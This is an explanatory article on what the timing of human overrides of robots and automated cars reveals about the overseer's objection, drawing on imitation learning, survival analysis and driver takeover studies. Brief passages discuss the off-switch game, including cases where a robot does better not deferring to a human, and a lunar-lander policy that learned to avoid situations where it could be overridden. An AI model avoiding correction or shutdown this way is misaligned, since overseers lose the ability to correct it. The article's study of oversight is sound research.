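# What the timing of a human override reveals about the overseer's objection

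## What an override is and why its timing is ambiguous

An override is any act by which a person stops, corrects or takes control of a running automated system. For example, a driver may pull the wheel away from a lane-keeping assistant, a drone operator may squeeze a joystick trigger to finish a landing by hand, or an office worker may stop a software agent halfway through a task. The overseer is the person who watches the system and can override it, and the objection is what the overseer wants the system not to do. An override gives only indirect evidence of the objection, because the overseer steps in at a particular moment and in a particular situation, usually without explaining why.

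Researchers in robotics and machine learning treat overrides as training data. Machines make mistakes outside the laboratory, often with people nearby, and taking over takes those people much less effort than demonstrating the full task. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* that a robot can learn from when people step in as well as from how they correct it. Timing is hard to interpret, though, because quite different objections can produce an override at the same moment, and a single objection can produce overrides at very different moments.

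### How systems learn from overrides

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a reward, a numerical score that it receives at each step. A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of a car and the cars around it. A policy is the rule by which the system picks an action in each state. The value function gives the expected total reward from following a policy from a given state onward, with later rewards counting for less. The form Q(s, a) gives the expected total for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A cost function assigns high numbers to states and actions that the system should avoid.

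Learning from overrides is a loop. The policy acts while the overseer watches. At some step the overseer takes over, perhaps steers for a few seconds, and hands control back. The computer records the states, the actions and the step at which control switched. Engineers then retrain the policy on the recording, and the loop starts again. Methods differ in what they extract from the recording.

The most direct approach copies what the overseer did. It grew out of imitation learning, where a policy that only copies recorded demonstrations drifts into states the expert never visited. The policy makes more errors there, so its losses can grow with the square of the task's length. DAgger, a 2011 algorithm by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, reduces this problem by letting the learner act and asking an expert for the right action in the states the learner reaches. In some versions, a weighted coin toss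 decides at every step whether the machine executes the expert's action or the learner's. A human expert can experience this as a lag in the controls and steer worse as a result.

In *HG-DAgger* (human-gated DAgger), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let a human expert decide when to take over from the learner. The learner drives while the car stays within a set of states the expert considers safe. When the car leaves that set, the expert takes over, steers back inside and returns control. The learner then trains only on the expert's actions during these takeovers. Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. On a real test car with simulated obstacles, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road, while DAgger had one collision and one road departure, and plain copying had one collision and six departures.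 They acknowledge that five obstacle layouts are not many. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, still lists the method among the standard ways to collect robot data.

HG-DAgger also makes a small, early use of timing. The learner is a group of neural networks, and the spread of their outputs is the measure of doubt. Kelly and colleagues logged the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of the log to get a threshold. In simulation, policies that started from states below the threshold collided about one-twelfth as often per metre as policies that started above it, so the moment of takeover did carry usable information about danger. This works only if people take over roughly at the edge of the permitted set. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the method does not suit settings where the expert cannot quickly spot and react to danger.

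*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) drops the requirement that the overseer steer well, because noticing a mistake is often easier than fixing it. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has noticed a real problem, but the car shouldn't learn to slam on the brakes. RLIF therefore assigns a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, and trains the policy to avoid the penalty.

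Overrides can also act as constraints. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) fits a function that scores actions, where lower is better. The score must stay below a fixed threshold on the steps the overseer let pass and rise above it on the steps around the takeover. During the takeover, the overseer's action must score lower than any alternative. The steps without intervention also count, since an overseer who could have stepped in and did not has implicitly accepted what the machine was doing. These steps add a lot of data with no extra work, and the learner picked up collision avoidance from about a minute of expert driving.

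### The off-switch game

AI safety researchers came separately to the idea of treating an override as evidence, by asking whether a machine would let a person switch it off at all. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this question as a game with one robot, one human and one proposed action. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or presses the switch.

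Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 6 on average if the human is rational, because the human lets the good plan through and stops the bad one. Since the robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, it does better by leaving its off switch working. If the human presses the switch, the robot learns that the plan's value was negative.

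Real people make mistakes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who lets the action proceed with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a noisier human. With β = 10 in the example above, pressing the switch raises the robot's belief that the plan was bad only from 40% to about 64%. If the human is noisy enough and the robot is sure enough of its plan, waiting is no longer worthwhile. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

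In the game, the human makes one decision about one announced action, so an override cannot be early or late. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) leaves a version with repeated interaction to future work. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) points out that a person who turns a robot off has also chosen not to correct it or talk to it, and that this choice is itself evidence about what the person wants. By the same reasoning, an overseer who acts at step 40 has chosen not to act at steps 1 to 39. The meaning of that delay depends on why the overseer was waiting.

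### The usual assumption about timing

Most methods settle that question by assumption. Spencer and colleagues explicitly assume that the overseer regards some region of states and actions as good enough, never steps in while the robot is inside it, and takes over as soon as the robot leaves. Luo and colleagues instead simulate an overseer who steps in with a high probability, such as 95%, whenever the overseer's own action would be better than the robot's by more than a set margin.

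Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) give a richer version in *MILE*. They ask whether you would stop a robot moving fast towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter, and whether you would still bother if the jar were plastic. In their model, the chance of an override rises with the gap between the value of the action the overseer would take and the value of the action they expect from the robot, minus a constant for the effort of stepping in. The model therefore includes a forecast, but only of the robot's next action, and only from the current state.

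*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) calls the common premise Markovian, meaning that the decision to override depends only on the current state and action. The paper's own recordings of people supervising simulated robots contradict this premise. If it held exactly, a learner could cut the recording into separate steps, label each one "override" or "no override", and shuffle them without losing information. Given the state and action at the step where the takeover came, it would not matter whether that was step 40 or step 400, or whether it followed a slow drift or a sudden lurch. The timing of the override would only identify the step the overseer objected to.

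Timing has seemed uninformative to many method designers because they assume that people override a robot as soon as it makes a mistake. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, find that most earlier work studied where and how people corrected a robot but overlooked the decision to step in at all. The assumption is convenient and may be accurate enough for a fast-reacting expert in a simple task, but it ignores that people may foresee a mistake and step in early, or react late.

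### Early and late overrides

The forbidden set is the set of states or actions that the overseer would rule out if asked with full information. An override is anticipatory if the overseer steps in before the system enters this set, because they expect that it will, and reactive if they step in after the objectionable behaviour has begun. Wang and colleagues cover both kinds when they describe people as correcting a robot that they believe is failing or will fail. The two can be hard to tell apart from the recording alone.

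Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, make a similar distinction based on what the overseer can see. In what they call reactive correction, the operator judges only from watching the robot move. In proactive correction, a headset also shows the operator the robot's next 30 planned actions, about a second and a half of motion, drawn in the air above the workbench, so that the operator can step in before the error. Takeovers that begin after an error include the recovery from it, and policies trained on such data made unnecessary recovery movements roughly ten times as often as policies trained on proactive corrections. Most overseers have no such preview, and the learner cannot tell what they foresaw.

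Suppose a robot arm is carrying a full mug across a desk, and an overseer stops it thirty centimetres short of a laptop. The overseer may have seen that the path led over the keyboard and predicted a spill. Or the overseer may object to any open drink that close to electronics, in which case the forbidden set is wide and the arm was already inside it, so the override was not early. Or the overseer may be cautious and would have stopped the arm at that distance on any path, including ones that turned away in time. The override also prevents anyone from finding out where the mug was going, which would have settled the matter.

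Late overrides are just as hard to interpret. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, describe a robot that veers off its path and an expert who takes over just before it hits a tree. The expert may have been distracted, may have missed a drift that built up from errors too small to notice one at a time, or may have noticed the drift early and trusted the robot to recover. An expert who doesn't mind the robot being on the grass and objects only to collisions would produce the same recording. That expert takes over when the event they object to is about to happen, whereas in the other cases the objection is to something that happened many steps earlier.

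A learner that misjudges an early override may forbid too much. If it penalises the step before the takeover, it penalises moving over a harmless part of the desk, and it may learn to avoid the whole side of the room where the laptop sits. Overseers' forecasts can also be wrong. *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) studies people who rescue robots that would have avoided the obstacle unaided.

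After a late override, the learner may forbid too little. The robot in the example learns to avoid trees but still leaves the path. Reinforcement learning carries a penalty back to earlier steps through the value function, but a fully trained policy incurs a penalty for leaving the path only if leaving makes a later override likely. If the robot can still swerve in time, it can wander onto the grass without penalty. Spreading the blame over more of the steps before the takeover repeats the first mistake, because some of those steps were acceptable.

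The two mistakes also differ in how easy they are to notice. A robot that has learned too little from a late override will err again, and the overseer will have to step in again, which is tiresome and sometimes dangerous but produces new data. A robot that has learned to avoid too much stays away from the places where anyone might correct it, and a method that treats the absence of overrides as approval will count this as success. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives an extreme example, using a simulated lunar lander and an overseer who steps in only when the lander descends too fast near the ground. The policy trained purely to avoid overrides learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

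## What goes into the time of an override, and what it cannot tell apart

A learner could avoid both mistakes if it knew how much of an override's timing comes from the objection and how much from the person. The logged time adds several things together. Something goes wrong, and the overseer then needs time to notice it, decide what to do and move a hand or a foot. An overseer who sees the problem coming can start earlier, by a forecast margin, which is how far ahead of the expected harm they choose to act. So:

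override time = start of the problem + detection + decision + movement − forecast margin

The latency of an override is the time from when the evidence warrants it to when the overseer acts. It is the sum of the times taken by detection, decision and movement, but the learner can observe only the total.

### How long each part takes

Accident investigators have studied these parts because courts want to know whether a driver could have avoided a crash. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) starts with the time a driver needs to perceive and recognise a hazard. Choosing a response then takes 0.45 seconds on average in the studies the paper draws on, and nearly always between 0.22 and 0.58 seconds. Moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake takes another 0.15 to 0.3 seconds. Drivers who have let the car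 steer may also have to put their hands back on the wheel, which took about 0.3 seconds in an earlier experiment by Damböck.

The machine can add its own lag. In *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (2018), four people pressed a button to stop a robot arm as close as possible to an egg without crushing it. With a standard learning algorithm, the arm stopped later than the button press by roughly the time the computer spent on its learning update. Anyone who logged only the arm's stop would attribute that lag to the person. The log can also be late in cars. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) found that in 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had begun to act while the assistance was still on. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, so this matters less than the human delays.

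The start of the problem is harder to date. Paula and colleagues could use the painted centre line of the road, which their simulated car drifted across in a bend. All 31 participants who still had the automation on reported feeling the need to take over as the car neared or crossed the line. Most hazards develop gradually and have no such marker, and *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* notes that drivers differ in how they read the early signs.

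*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023), a paper from the self-driving car company Waymo, offers a substitute. It uses a trained model to predict where a nearby car will be, and compares an older prediction with a newer one about the same moment. Surprise is high when the newer prediction makes likely something that the older one had made unlikely, such as a car cutting in. The clock can start when surprise begins, but that point depends on the settings. In the paper's two examples, surprise began earlier when the older prediction was made further back in time. Starting the clock half a second earlier adds half a second to the estimated latency, although the overseer did nothing differently.

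### A cart in a corridor

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A cart rolls along a corridor at a constant speed v. The overseer doesn't want it on the floor beyond b = 10 m, and the learner doesn't know b. If the overseer has latency L and forecast margin M, both in seconds, they stop the cart at

x = b + v(L − M)

Some possible overseers:

| Overseer | b | L | M | Stop at 1 m/s | Stop at 3 m/s |
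|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, forecasts entry | 10 m | 0.5 s | 2 s | 8.5 m | 5.5 m |
| Slow, reacts to entry | 10 m | 1.2 s | 0 s | 11.2 m | 13.6 m |
| Slow, reacts, nearer boundary | 1.9 m | 1.2 s | 0 s | 3.1 m | 5.5 m |
| Slow, forecasts further ahead | 10 m | 1.2 s | 2.7 s | 8.5 m | 5.5 m |

Suppose the learner sees the overseer stop the cart once, at 5.5 m, while it is moving at 3 m/s. The overseer may have forecast that the cart would cross the 10 m line, or they may object to everything beyond 1.9 m and have taken 1.2 seconds to react. The two explanations differ on whether the overseer objects to the cart being between 1.9 m and 10 m, a stretch of about eight metres, and more stops at the same speed won't show which is right.

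Testing the cart at a second speed tells the two overseers apart. At 1 m/s, the forecasting overseer stops the cart at 8.5 m and the reacting one stops it at 3.1 m. The learner can plot stopping position against speed and draw a straight line through the points. The slope is L − M, and the line's value at zero speed is b, because a stationary cart covers no distance during a delay or a margin.

The line gives only the difference between L and M. The first and last overseers in the table produce the same stops at every speed. If the learner needs only b, the difference is enough, but it can mislead when L or M changes. If the overseer gets tired and needs 0.7 seconds longer to react, the stops at 3 m/s move 2.1 m down the corridor, and a learner that cannot tell latency from margin may infer that the overseer has become more tolerant. The difference also doesn't show whether an overseer forecast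 the problem or reacted to it. Someone with L = 1.2 and M = 0.7 sees the problem coming and stops the cart half a second after it enters the forbidden floor, but the recording is the same as for someone who saw nothing coming and reacted in half a second.

To separate the two, an experimenter could make the cart fail unpredictably and time the response. That gives L for sudden faults, which may differ from L in ordinary supervision because latency changes with urgency. In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, most drivers deciding whether to turn left took longer to respond when the oncoming car would take longer to arrive. Changes in latency also distort the straight-line estimate of the boundary. Suppose a purely reacting overseer takes 1.2 seconds at 1 m/s and 0.6 seconds at 3 m/s. The stops fall at 11.2 m and 11.8 m, and the line through them puts the boundary at 10.9 m instead of 10 m.

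A margin that stays constant in metres is worse, because varying the speed reveals the latency but not b. An overseer with a latency of 0.5 seconds who always acts 3 m before a boundary at 10 m stops the cart at 7.5 m and 8.5 m. So does an overseer with the same latency, no margin and a boundary at 7 m, and the two match at every speed. People may well judge by distance as well as time, and *How Sure is the Driver?*, another study of left turns, looked at both the distance and the time gap to the oncoming car. Changing where the cart is going could help in the corridor. If it is plainly about to turn into a side passage at 8 m, an overseer who worries about the floor beyond 10 m can let it go, while one who objects to everything past 7 m will stop it.

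### The stop as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan offer a general way to learn from a stop. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, they treat many kinds of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes more or less in line with their goals. The learner has to work out what the options were and which robot behaviour each one stands for. With an off button, the person can press it or do nothing. Doing nothing stands for the rest of the robot's planned path. Pressing at time t stands for the path up to t, followed by standing still until the task's time runs out. If r is the total reward of a path, the probability of pressing is

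exp(β·r(stop)) / [exp(β·r(stop)) + exp(β·r(continue))]

A larger β here means a more consistent person, whereas in the off-switch game it means a less consistent one. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to shift its belief towards rewards that would make the press likely.

Suppose again that the overseer stops the cart at 5.5 m, and that the cart loses one point for every second on forbidden floor, which runs from b to the end of the corridor. If b is 10 m, the cart loses nothing by stopping and would lose points by continuing, so a press is likely. If b is 1.9 m, the cart is already on forbidden floor and loses as many points standing still as rolling on, so the probability of a press is one half. The learner will therefore lean towards 10 m, which is right if the overseer made a forecast and wrong if they were slow. The formula compares stopping now with never stopping, so it cannot explain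 why the overseer didn't press a second earlier.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, make the stopping time itself the choice. They assume that the person sees the robot's whole planned path and picks a point at which to end it. The probability of stopping at t is

exp(β·r(path up to t)) / Σₖ exp(β·r(path up to k))

where k runs over every possible stopping time. This does use the timing, but it has no term for latency or for a forecast margin. Say the cart earns a point for each metre before b and loses a point for each metre after it. The best place to stop is exactly b, and stops at 8.5 m and 11.5 m are equally probable. The learner treats early and late stops as noise around the boundary. An overseer who consistently stops 1.5 m early will therefore pull the inferred boundary 1.5 m too close, and further stops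 only make the learner more confident.

Ghosal and colleagues show that β should be chosen carefully. They ask people for feedback about a reward that the learner already knows, and fit β to the answers. Overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it, because after a mistaken choice the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as β grows. But β only changes how widely the stops scatter, not where they are centred. When simulated people gave demonstrations after misjudging how likely good and bad outcomes were, a fitted β did no better than a default value. An overcautious overseer has much the same bias. The evidence on stops comes only from simulation, since the seven people in the user study gave demonstrations and comparisons.

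Their calibration idea may be more useful for timing than for β. If an overseer first guards a boundary that the learner knows, the learner can measure L − M directly from the stops and then use that figure for a boundary it doesn't know. This works as long as the overseer behaves the same way in both tasks.

Even a perfectly timed stop only compares a path with its own beginning, so it can show that the cart should have halted but not that it should have turned left. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons between whole paths therefore rule out more candidate rewards than emergency stops do.

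### The likelihood of waiting

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, uses the waiting as well as the stop. Its basic quantity is the hazard rate h(t), the rate at which overrides occur at time t among runs that have had none so far. The likelihood of an override at time t is the hazard at t times the probability of no earlier override:

f(t) = h(t) · exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

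With separate steps, this becomes hₖ · (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₖ₋₁). A run that ends without an override contributes only the probability of getting that far without one. *Time After Time* (2025), which is about choosing both when to intervene and what to do, uses the same product. The Cox model, a common hazard model, multiplies a baseline hazard by a factor for each feature of the situation. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) fits one to drivers' reaction times.

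Wang and Zhou apply the idea to overrides on real roads. They took 1,887 episodes in which an assisted car was closing on the car ahead, 308 of which ended with the assistance switching off. Such data contain no alert to measure time from, so they measure it from when the gap begins to close. They follow each episode for up to three seconds and estimate the hazard for every quarter-second, which depends on the time elapsed, the closing speed and the looming (the closing speed divided by the gap). They also simulate how a typical human driver would have handled the last second and measure how much greater the actual looming is than in the simulation. For every 0.01 per second of excess, the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter-second were about 20% higher.

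The extra term improved prediction only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.765 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wang and Zhou also warn against treating the 0.34-second delay in their simulated driver as a reaction time, because it includes the vehicle's response and the processing of the signals. Still, the term uses the past second of driving, and a hazard can depend on as much history as the data require. A hazard therefore fits the robot supervisors studied by Teegavarapu and colleagues better than the momentary-state premise does, because those supervisors tended to take over after progress had levelled off or reversed.

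The learner still faces the corridor problem when using the formula. A hazard that jumps at 5.5 m could still reflect a forecast about 10 m or a slow reaction to 1.9 m. Someone has to build the latency and the margin into h, using separate evidence of their size.

### When silence counts as evidence

In the likelihood, each step without an override lowers the probability that the overseer was already objecting. The size of that drop should depend on whether they were watching. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an overseer has a 2% chance per step of stopping a machine they don't object to and a 30% chance once they do object. They stop it at step 40, and we want to know whether the objection began then or at step 20.

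If the overseer was watching throughout, twenty quiet steps have a probability of 0.98²⁰, about 0.67, if the objection began at step 40, and 0.7²⁰, about 0.0008, if it began at step 20. The silence is therefore roughly 840 times as probable under the later start. If the overseer was reading messages and looked up at step 40, the silence was certain either way and is not evidence for either start. Even a 10% chance that the overseer was away for those twenty steps cuts the ratio from 840 to about 7.

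Few learning methods account for an overseer who isn't always watching. Wang and Fitzgerald test the hypothesis that people judge a robot continuously and step in once its deviations have added up, so that each step before the override is worse than the last. This assumes that the person is watching the whole time. Spencer and colleagues make the same assumption when they count steps without an override as acceptance.

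Researchers have long known that overseers may be absent in other settings. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a tile where the agent loses 30 points if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise, so the lack of a penalty doesn't show whether stepping there is allowed. In *DQN-TAMER* (2018), a simulated trainer responds at each step with some probability and leaves for good after a certain time.

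A practical remedy is to count only the time when the overseer was watching. *Frailty-Aware Transformer for Recurrent Survival Modeling of Driver Retention in Ride-Hailing Platforms* (2025) does something similar for drivers who log off a ride-hailing app. Drivers cannot log off with a passenger on board, so the hazard builds up only while they are idle. For overrides, the learner needs a record or an estimate of where the overseer was looking. *Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) simulates the gaze of a person supervising several drones and predicts whether they will notice a critical icon. The paper leaves open how accurate that simulation has to be.

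Even an overseer who is watching may fail to override. In a second scenario, Paula and colleagues had the automation brake hard for no reason while a truck followed close behind. The driver could override it only by pressing the accelerator, and 25 of the 32 participants failed to do so, although half of the group had received written instructions. A learner that treated the lack of an override as approval would conclude that most drivers approve of braking hard for no reason in front of a truck.

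### The harm that never happened

An early override removes different evidence, because nobody sees what would have happened next, as with the mug that stopped short of the laptop. The recording looks the same whether the overseer forecast harm correctly or raised a false alarm. As overseers get better at preventing harm, fewer of their forecasts can be checked.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. When a judge's decision leaves a defendant in jail before trial, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) points out that lenders face the same problem, because only people who get a loan can repay it or default. In override data, the runs that the overseer allowed to continue are like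 the released defendants, because only they show what happens without an override.

Those runs help only if they resemble the ones the overseer stopped. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) sets out one requirement, that every kind of case must have some chance of getting the decision that reveals the outcome. If the overseer always stops the cart when it approaches 6 m at full speed, there are no data on what would have happened otherwise, and the learner can only extrapolate. The overseer may also see things that the log leaves out, such as a puddle or a child at the end of the corridor. The runs they allow are then safer than they look in the log. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then only narrow the answer to a range.

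Differences between overseers can fill part of the gap. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies cases where two or more people make the same kind of decision. In the corridor, a relaxed overseer who waits until 8.5 m to override lets us see what the cart does over the three metres that a cautious colleague never lets it cover. For a fair comparison, overseers should be assigned to runs at random, since otherwise the relaxed overseer may have the better-behaved carts.

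The other option is to simulate what would have happened without the takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports such simulations for 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel. The researchers ran the same version of the driving software from the moment of each takeover and checked whether the car would have touched anything. The simulations produced 29 contacts, and in more than 99.9% of cases there was none. Only a tiny fraction of the disengagements had to do with safety, so this result doesn't mean that 99.9% of the operators' forecasts were wrong.

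Other road users' reactions are hard to simulate. Schwall and colleagues imagine a car that slows for a pedestrian at the kerb until its operator takes over and keeps up the speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If a simulation without the override lets the car slow but keeps the driver behind on the recorded path, the two collide, although a real driver would have braked. Schwall and colleagues therefore replace the recorded path with a model of human braking and swerving, which gives a single response to each situation. They call such results "informative, but not definitive". Their test also counts only physical contact, so it would mark an override as unnecessary if the operator objected to the car passing a cyclist too closely.

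## How fast people react: takeover requests, urgency and accumulating evidence

The simplest way to include latency in a timing model is to treat it as a constant. If every overseer needed 1.5 seconds to react, a learner could count back 1.5 seconds from each override to find the moment when the evidence first justified it. Traffic researchers have timed people's reactions for decades, so driving is a good place to check whether such a constant exists.

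### Takeover requests

Many of the measurements concern takeover requests, the alerts that prompt the driver of an automated vehicle to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. Takeover time was measured from the alert, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. There were 520 average times, one for each group of drivers in each condition. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from drivers who were given a 60-second countdown.

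Zhang and colleagues analysed the averages in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which isolates the effect of one change. They also correlated 18 features of the experiments with takeover time across the whole collection. This uses more data but can mislead because, for example, experiments with more realistic simulators tended to have older participants. Finally, they fitted a regression that estimates the effects together and gives each experiment its own baseline.

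Comparisons within experiments show how much a single change can matter. The time budget in the first row is the time between the alert and the collision or other limit the automation is about to reach.

| Change within the same experiment | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
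| Alert instead of no alert | −0.58 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a purely visual alert | −1.41 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Driver can anticipate the alert | −0.54 s |

The last three rows rest on five or fewer studies each. The effects of urgency and handheld devices are better supported, since all three analyses agree on them. For a driver who is busy with a visual task and gets a sound alert, the regression gives an average of 2.15 seconds when urgency is high and 3.43 seconds when it is low.

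Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over, instead of reacting as fast as they can. Zhang and colleagues explain this with an older distinction from research on braking, between a driver's ability to intervene quickly and the motivation to do so. This distinction may also explain why they found no consistent effect of age, although people process information more slowly as they get older.

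A learner could allow for urgency by subtracting a longer reaction time in relaxed situations than in urgent ones. However, drivers also differ more from one another in relaxed situations. Across 397 conditions, the mean takeover time and its standard deviation correlated at 0.82, so the largest corrections are the least reliable. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, which makes the reported delays too short.

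In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found no agreement on a single takeover time for all situations. For 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, they calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the experiments, which were mostly run in simulators. They also note that takeover times usually have a long tail of slow drivers, which a mean does not show.

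Pooled analyses can even differ on the direction of an effect. In a later analysis of 51 studies, urgent requests were associated with takeover times about 37% longer, and heavier traffic with shorter ones. Zhang and colleagues found roughly the reverse on both points. In one of the experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers without another task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A learner that took its correction from the wrong analysis could adjust in the wrong direction.

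These times also measure the wrong thing for a learner meant to infer objections. All but 34 of the 520 averages come from conditions with an alert, which signals that the machine needs help, so the driver can take over without judging the machine's behaviour. The times measure readiness, meaning how soon a person can put down a phone, look up and get their hands on the wheel.

Zhang and colleagues also excluded experiments in which the hazard and the alert appeared at different times. In one, drivers could see the obstacle three seconds before the alert and take over early. Excluding these experiments makes sense when the aim is to measure the response to a known signal, but they are also the most like an ordinary override. In a driver-initiated takeover, the driver acts without a request, so there is no alert to time the response from.

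### Braking when nobody gives an alert

Emergency braking in manual driving is closer to an ordinary override, because the driver has to notice the danger unaided. A much-cited 2000 review by Green also proposed constant reaction times for braking: 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for events the driver fully expects, 1.25 seconds for unexpected but common events such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for real surprises such as something suddenly entering the driver's path.

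Markkula, Engström and colleagues (2016), in *A farewell to brake reaction times*, checked such values against recordings of 116 crashes and 241 near-crashes on real roads. In all of them, a car, truck or bus was closing in on the vehicle ahead. Their measure of urgency is again looming, here taken from the growth of the other vehicle's image on the driver's retina. If θ is the angle that the vehicle takes up in the driver's view and θ̇ is the rate at which this angle grows, then

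inverse tau = θ̇ / θ

At a constant closing speed, inverse tau is roughly one divided by the time to collision, so a value of 0.2 per second means a collision in about five seconds. Markkula and colleagues determined when each driver began to brake by fitting a curve to the vehicle's deceleration. The curve had a flat stretch, a steady ramp and another flat stretch, and they took the start of the ramp as the start of braking.

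In 142 of the events, looming had already reached 0.2 per second when the driver looked back at the road. All but one of these drivers braked within a second, and on average they took 0.42 seconds. In another 122 events, the driver was watching the road as looming passed that level. Of these drivers, 20 had already braked, 80 braked within the next second, and 22 took longer.

Reaction times are much less regular when measured from the brake lights of the vehicle ahead. In 59% of the events the lights were on the whole time, so they cannot explain when the driver braked. In more than half of the 90 events where they came on while the driver was looking, the driver braked more than a second later, sometimes five or six seconds later.

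Markkula and colleagues conclude that a reaction time of 1.5 seconds mostly measures how long the situation took to become urgent after the experimenter started timing. Four simulator studies support this. They used the same kind of scenario with different speeds, gaps and braking strengths, and their average reaction times ranged from 1 to 3 seconds. The pattern from the real crashes and near-crashes accounted for 73% of the variation in those averages.

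The data exclude drivers who braked early enough to avoid both a crash and a near-crash. Markkula and colleagues accept that this may bias their distributions. They argue that it cannot explain why so few drivers braked long after looming reached 0.2 per second, and that the simulator studies, which have no such selection, show the same dependence on urgency. This defends the link between urgency and braking well. But the missing drivers matter a great deal for a model of overrides, because they acted on a forecast.

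The end of the delay is also hard to time precisely. Drivers in less urgent situations pressed the brake more gradually, and many takeover experiments record a response only when the brake pedal passes 10% of its travel or the steering wheel turns by two degrees. These experiments therefore record a gentle override later than a sharp one that began at the same moment.

A learner could still keep a short fixed delay but count it from the moment danger reaches a set level instead of from an event. A rule such as "brake when inverse tau reaches 0.2" is a momentary-state model, because the response depends only on the current situation. It fits the average driver in these recordings fairly well, but it doesn't explain why drivers who were watching the road differed so much from one another, or why those who looked up later, when the situation was more urgent, reacted faster.

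### Evidence that builds up

Evidence accumulation models can explain both. They come from laboratory studies of simple decisions, and they assume that a person adds up noisy evidence until there is enough of it to act on. In the most common version, the drift–diffusion model, D is the running total of evidence in favour of acting. Over a very short time dt, it changes by

dD = v dt + σ dW

The first term is the systematic part, where the drift v is the rate at which evidence comes in, so stronger evidence gives a higher v. The second term is noise, where dW is a random step that averages zero and σ sets its size. The person commits to acting when D reaches a boundary a. The model usually adds a non-decision time for taking in the scene and moving the hand or foot. Non-decision time is the only part of latency from the previous section that a learner could reasonably subtract as a constant.

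If the total starts at zero and the drift v is constant, the average time to reach the boundary a is a/v, with a standard deviation of σ√(a/v³). With a boundary of 1, a σ of 0.3 and a drift of 0.5 per second, the person decides after 2 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.85 seconds. If the drift rises to 2 per second, the average falls to 0.5 seconds and the standard deviation to about 0.11. Stronger evidence therefore makes people faster and more consistent. The link between mean and spread in the takeover experiments is what we would expect if people accumulate evidence, although other differences between the experiments could also produce it.

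The boundary corresponds to the intervention threshold, which is how much error or danger the overseer tolerates before overriding. An overseer with a high boundary waits for more evidence than one with a low boundary, even if both see the same thing and dislike it equally.

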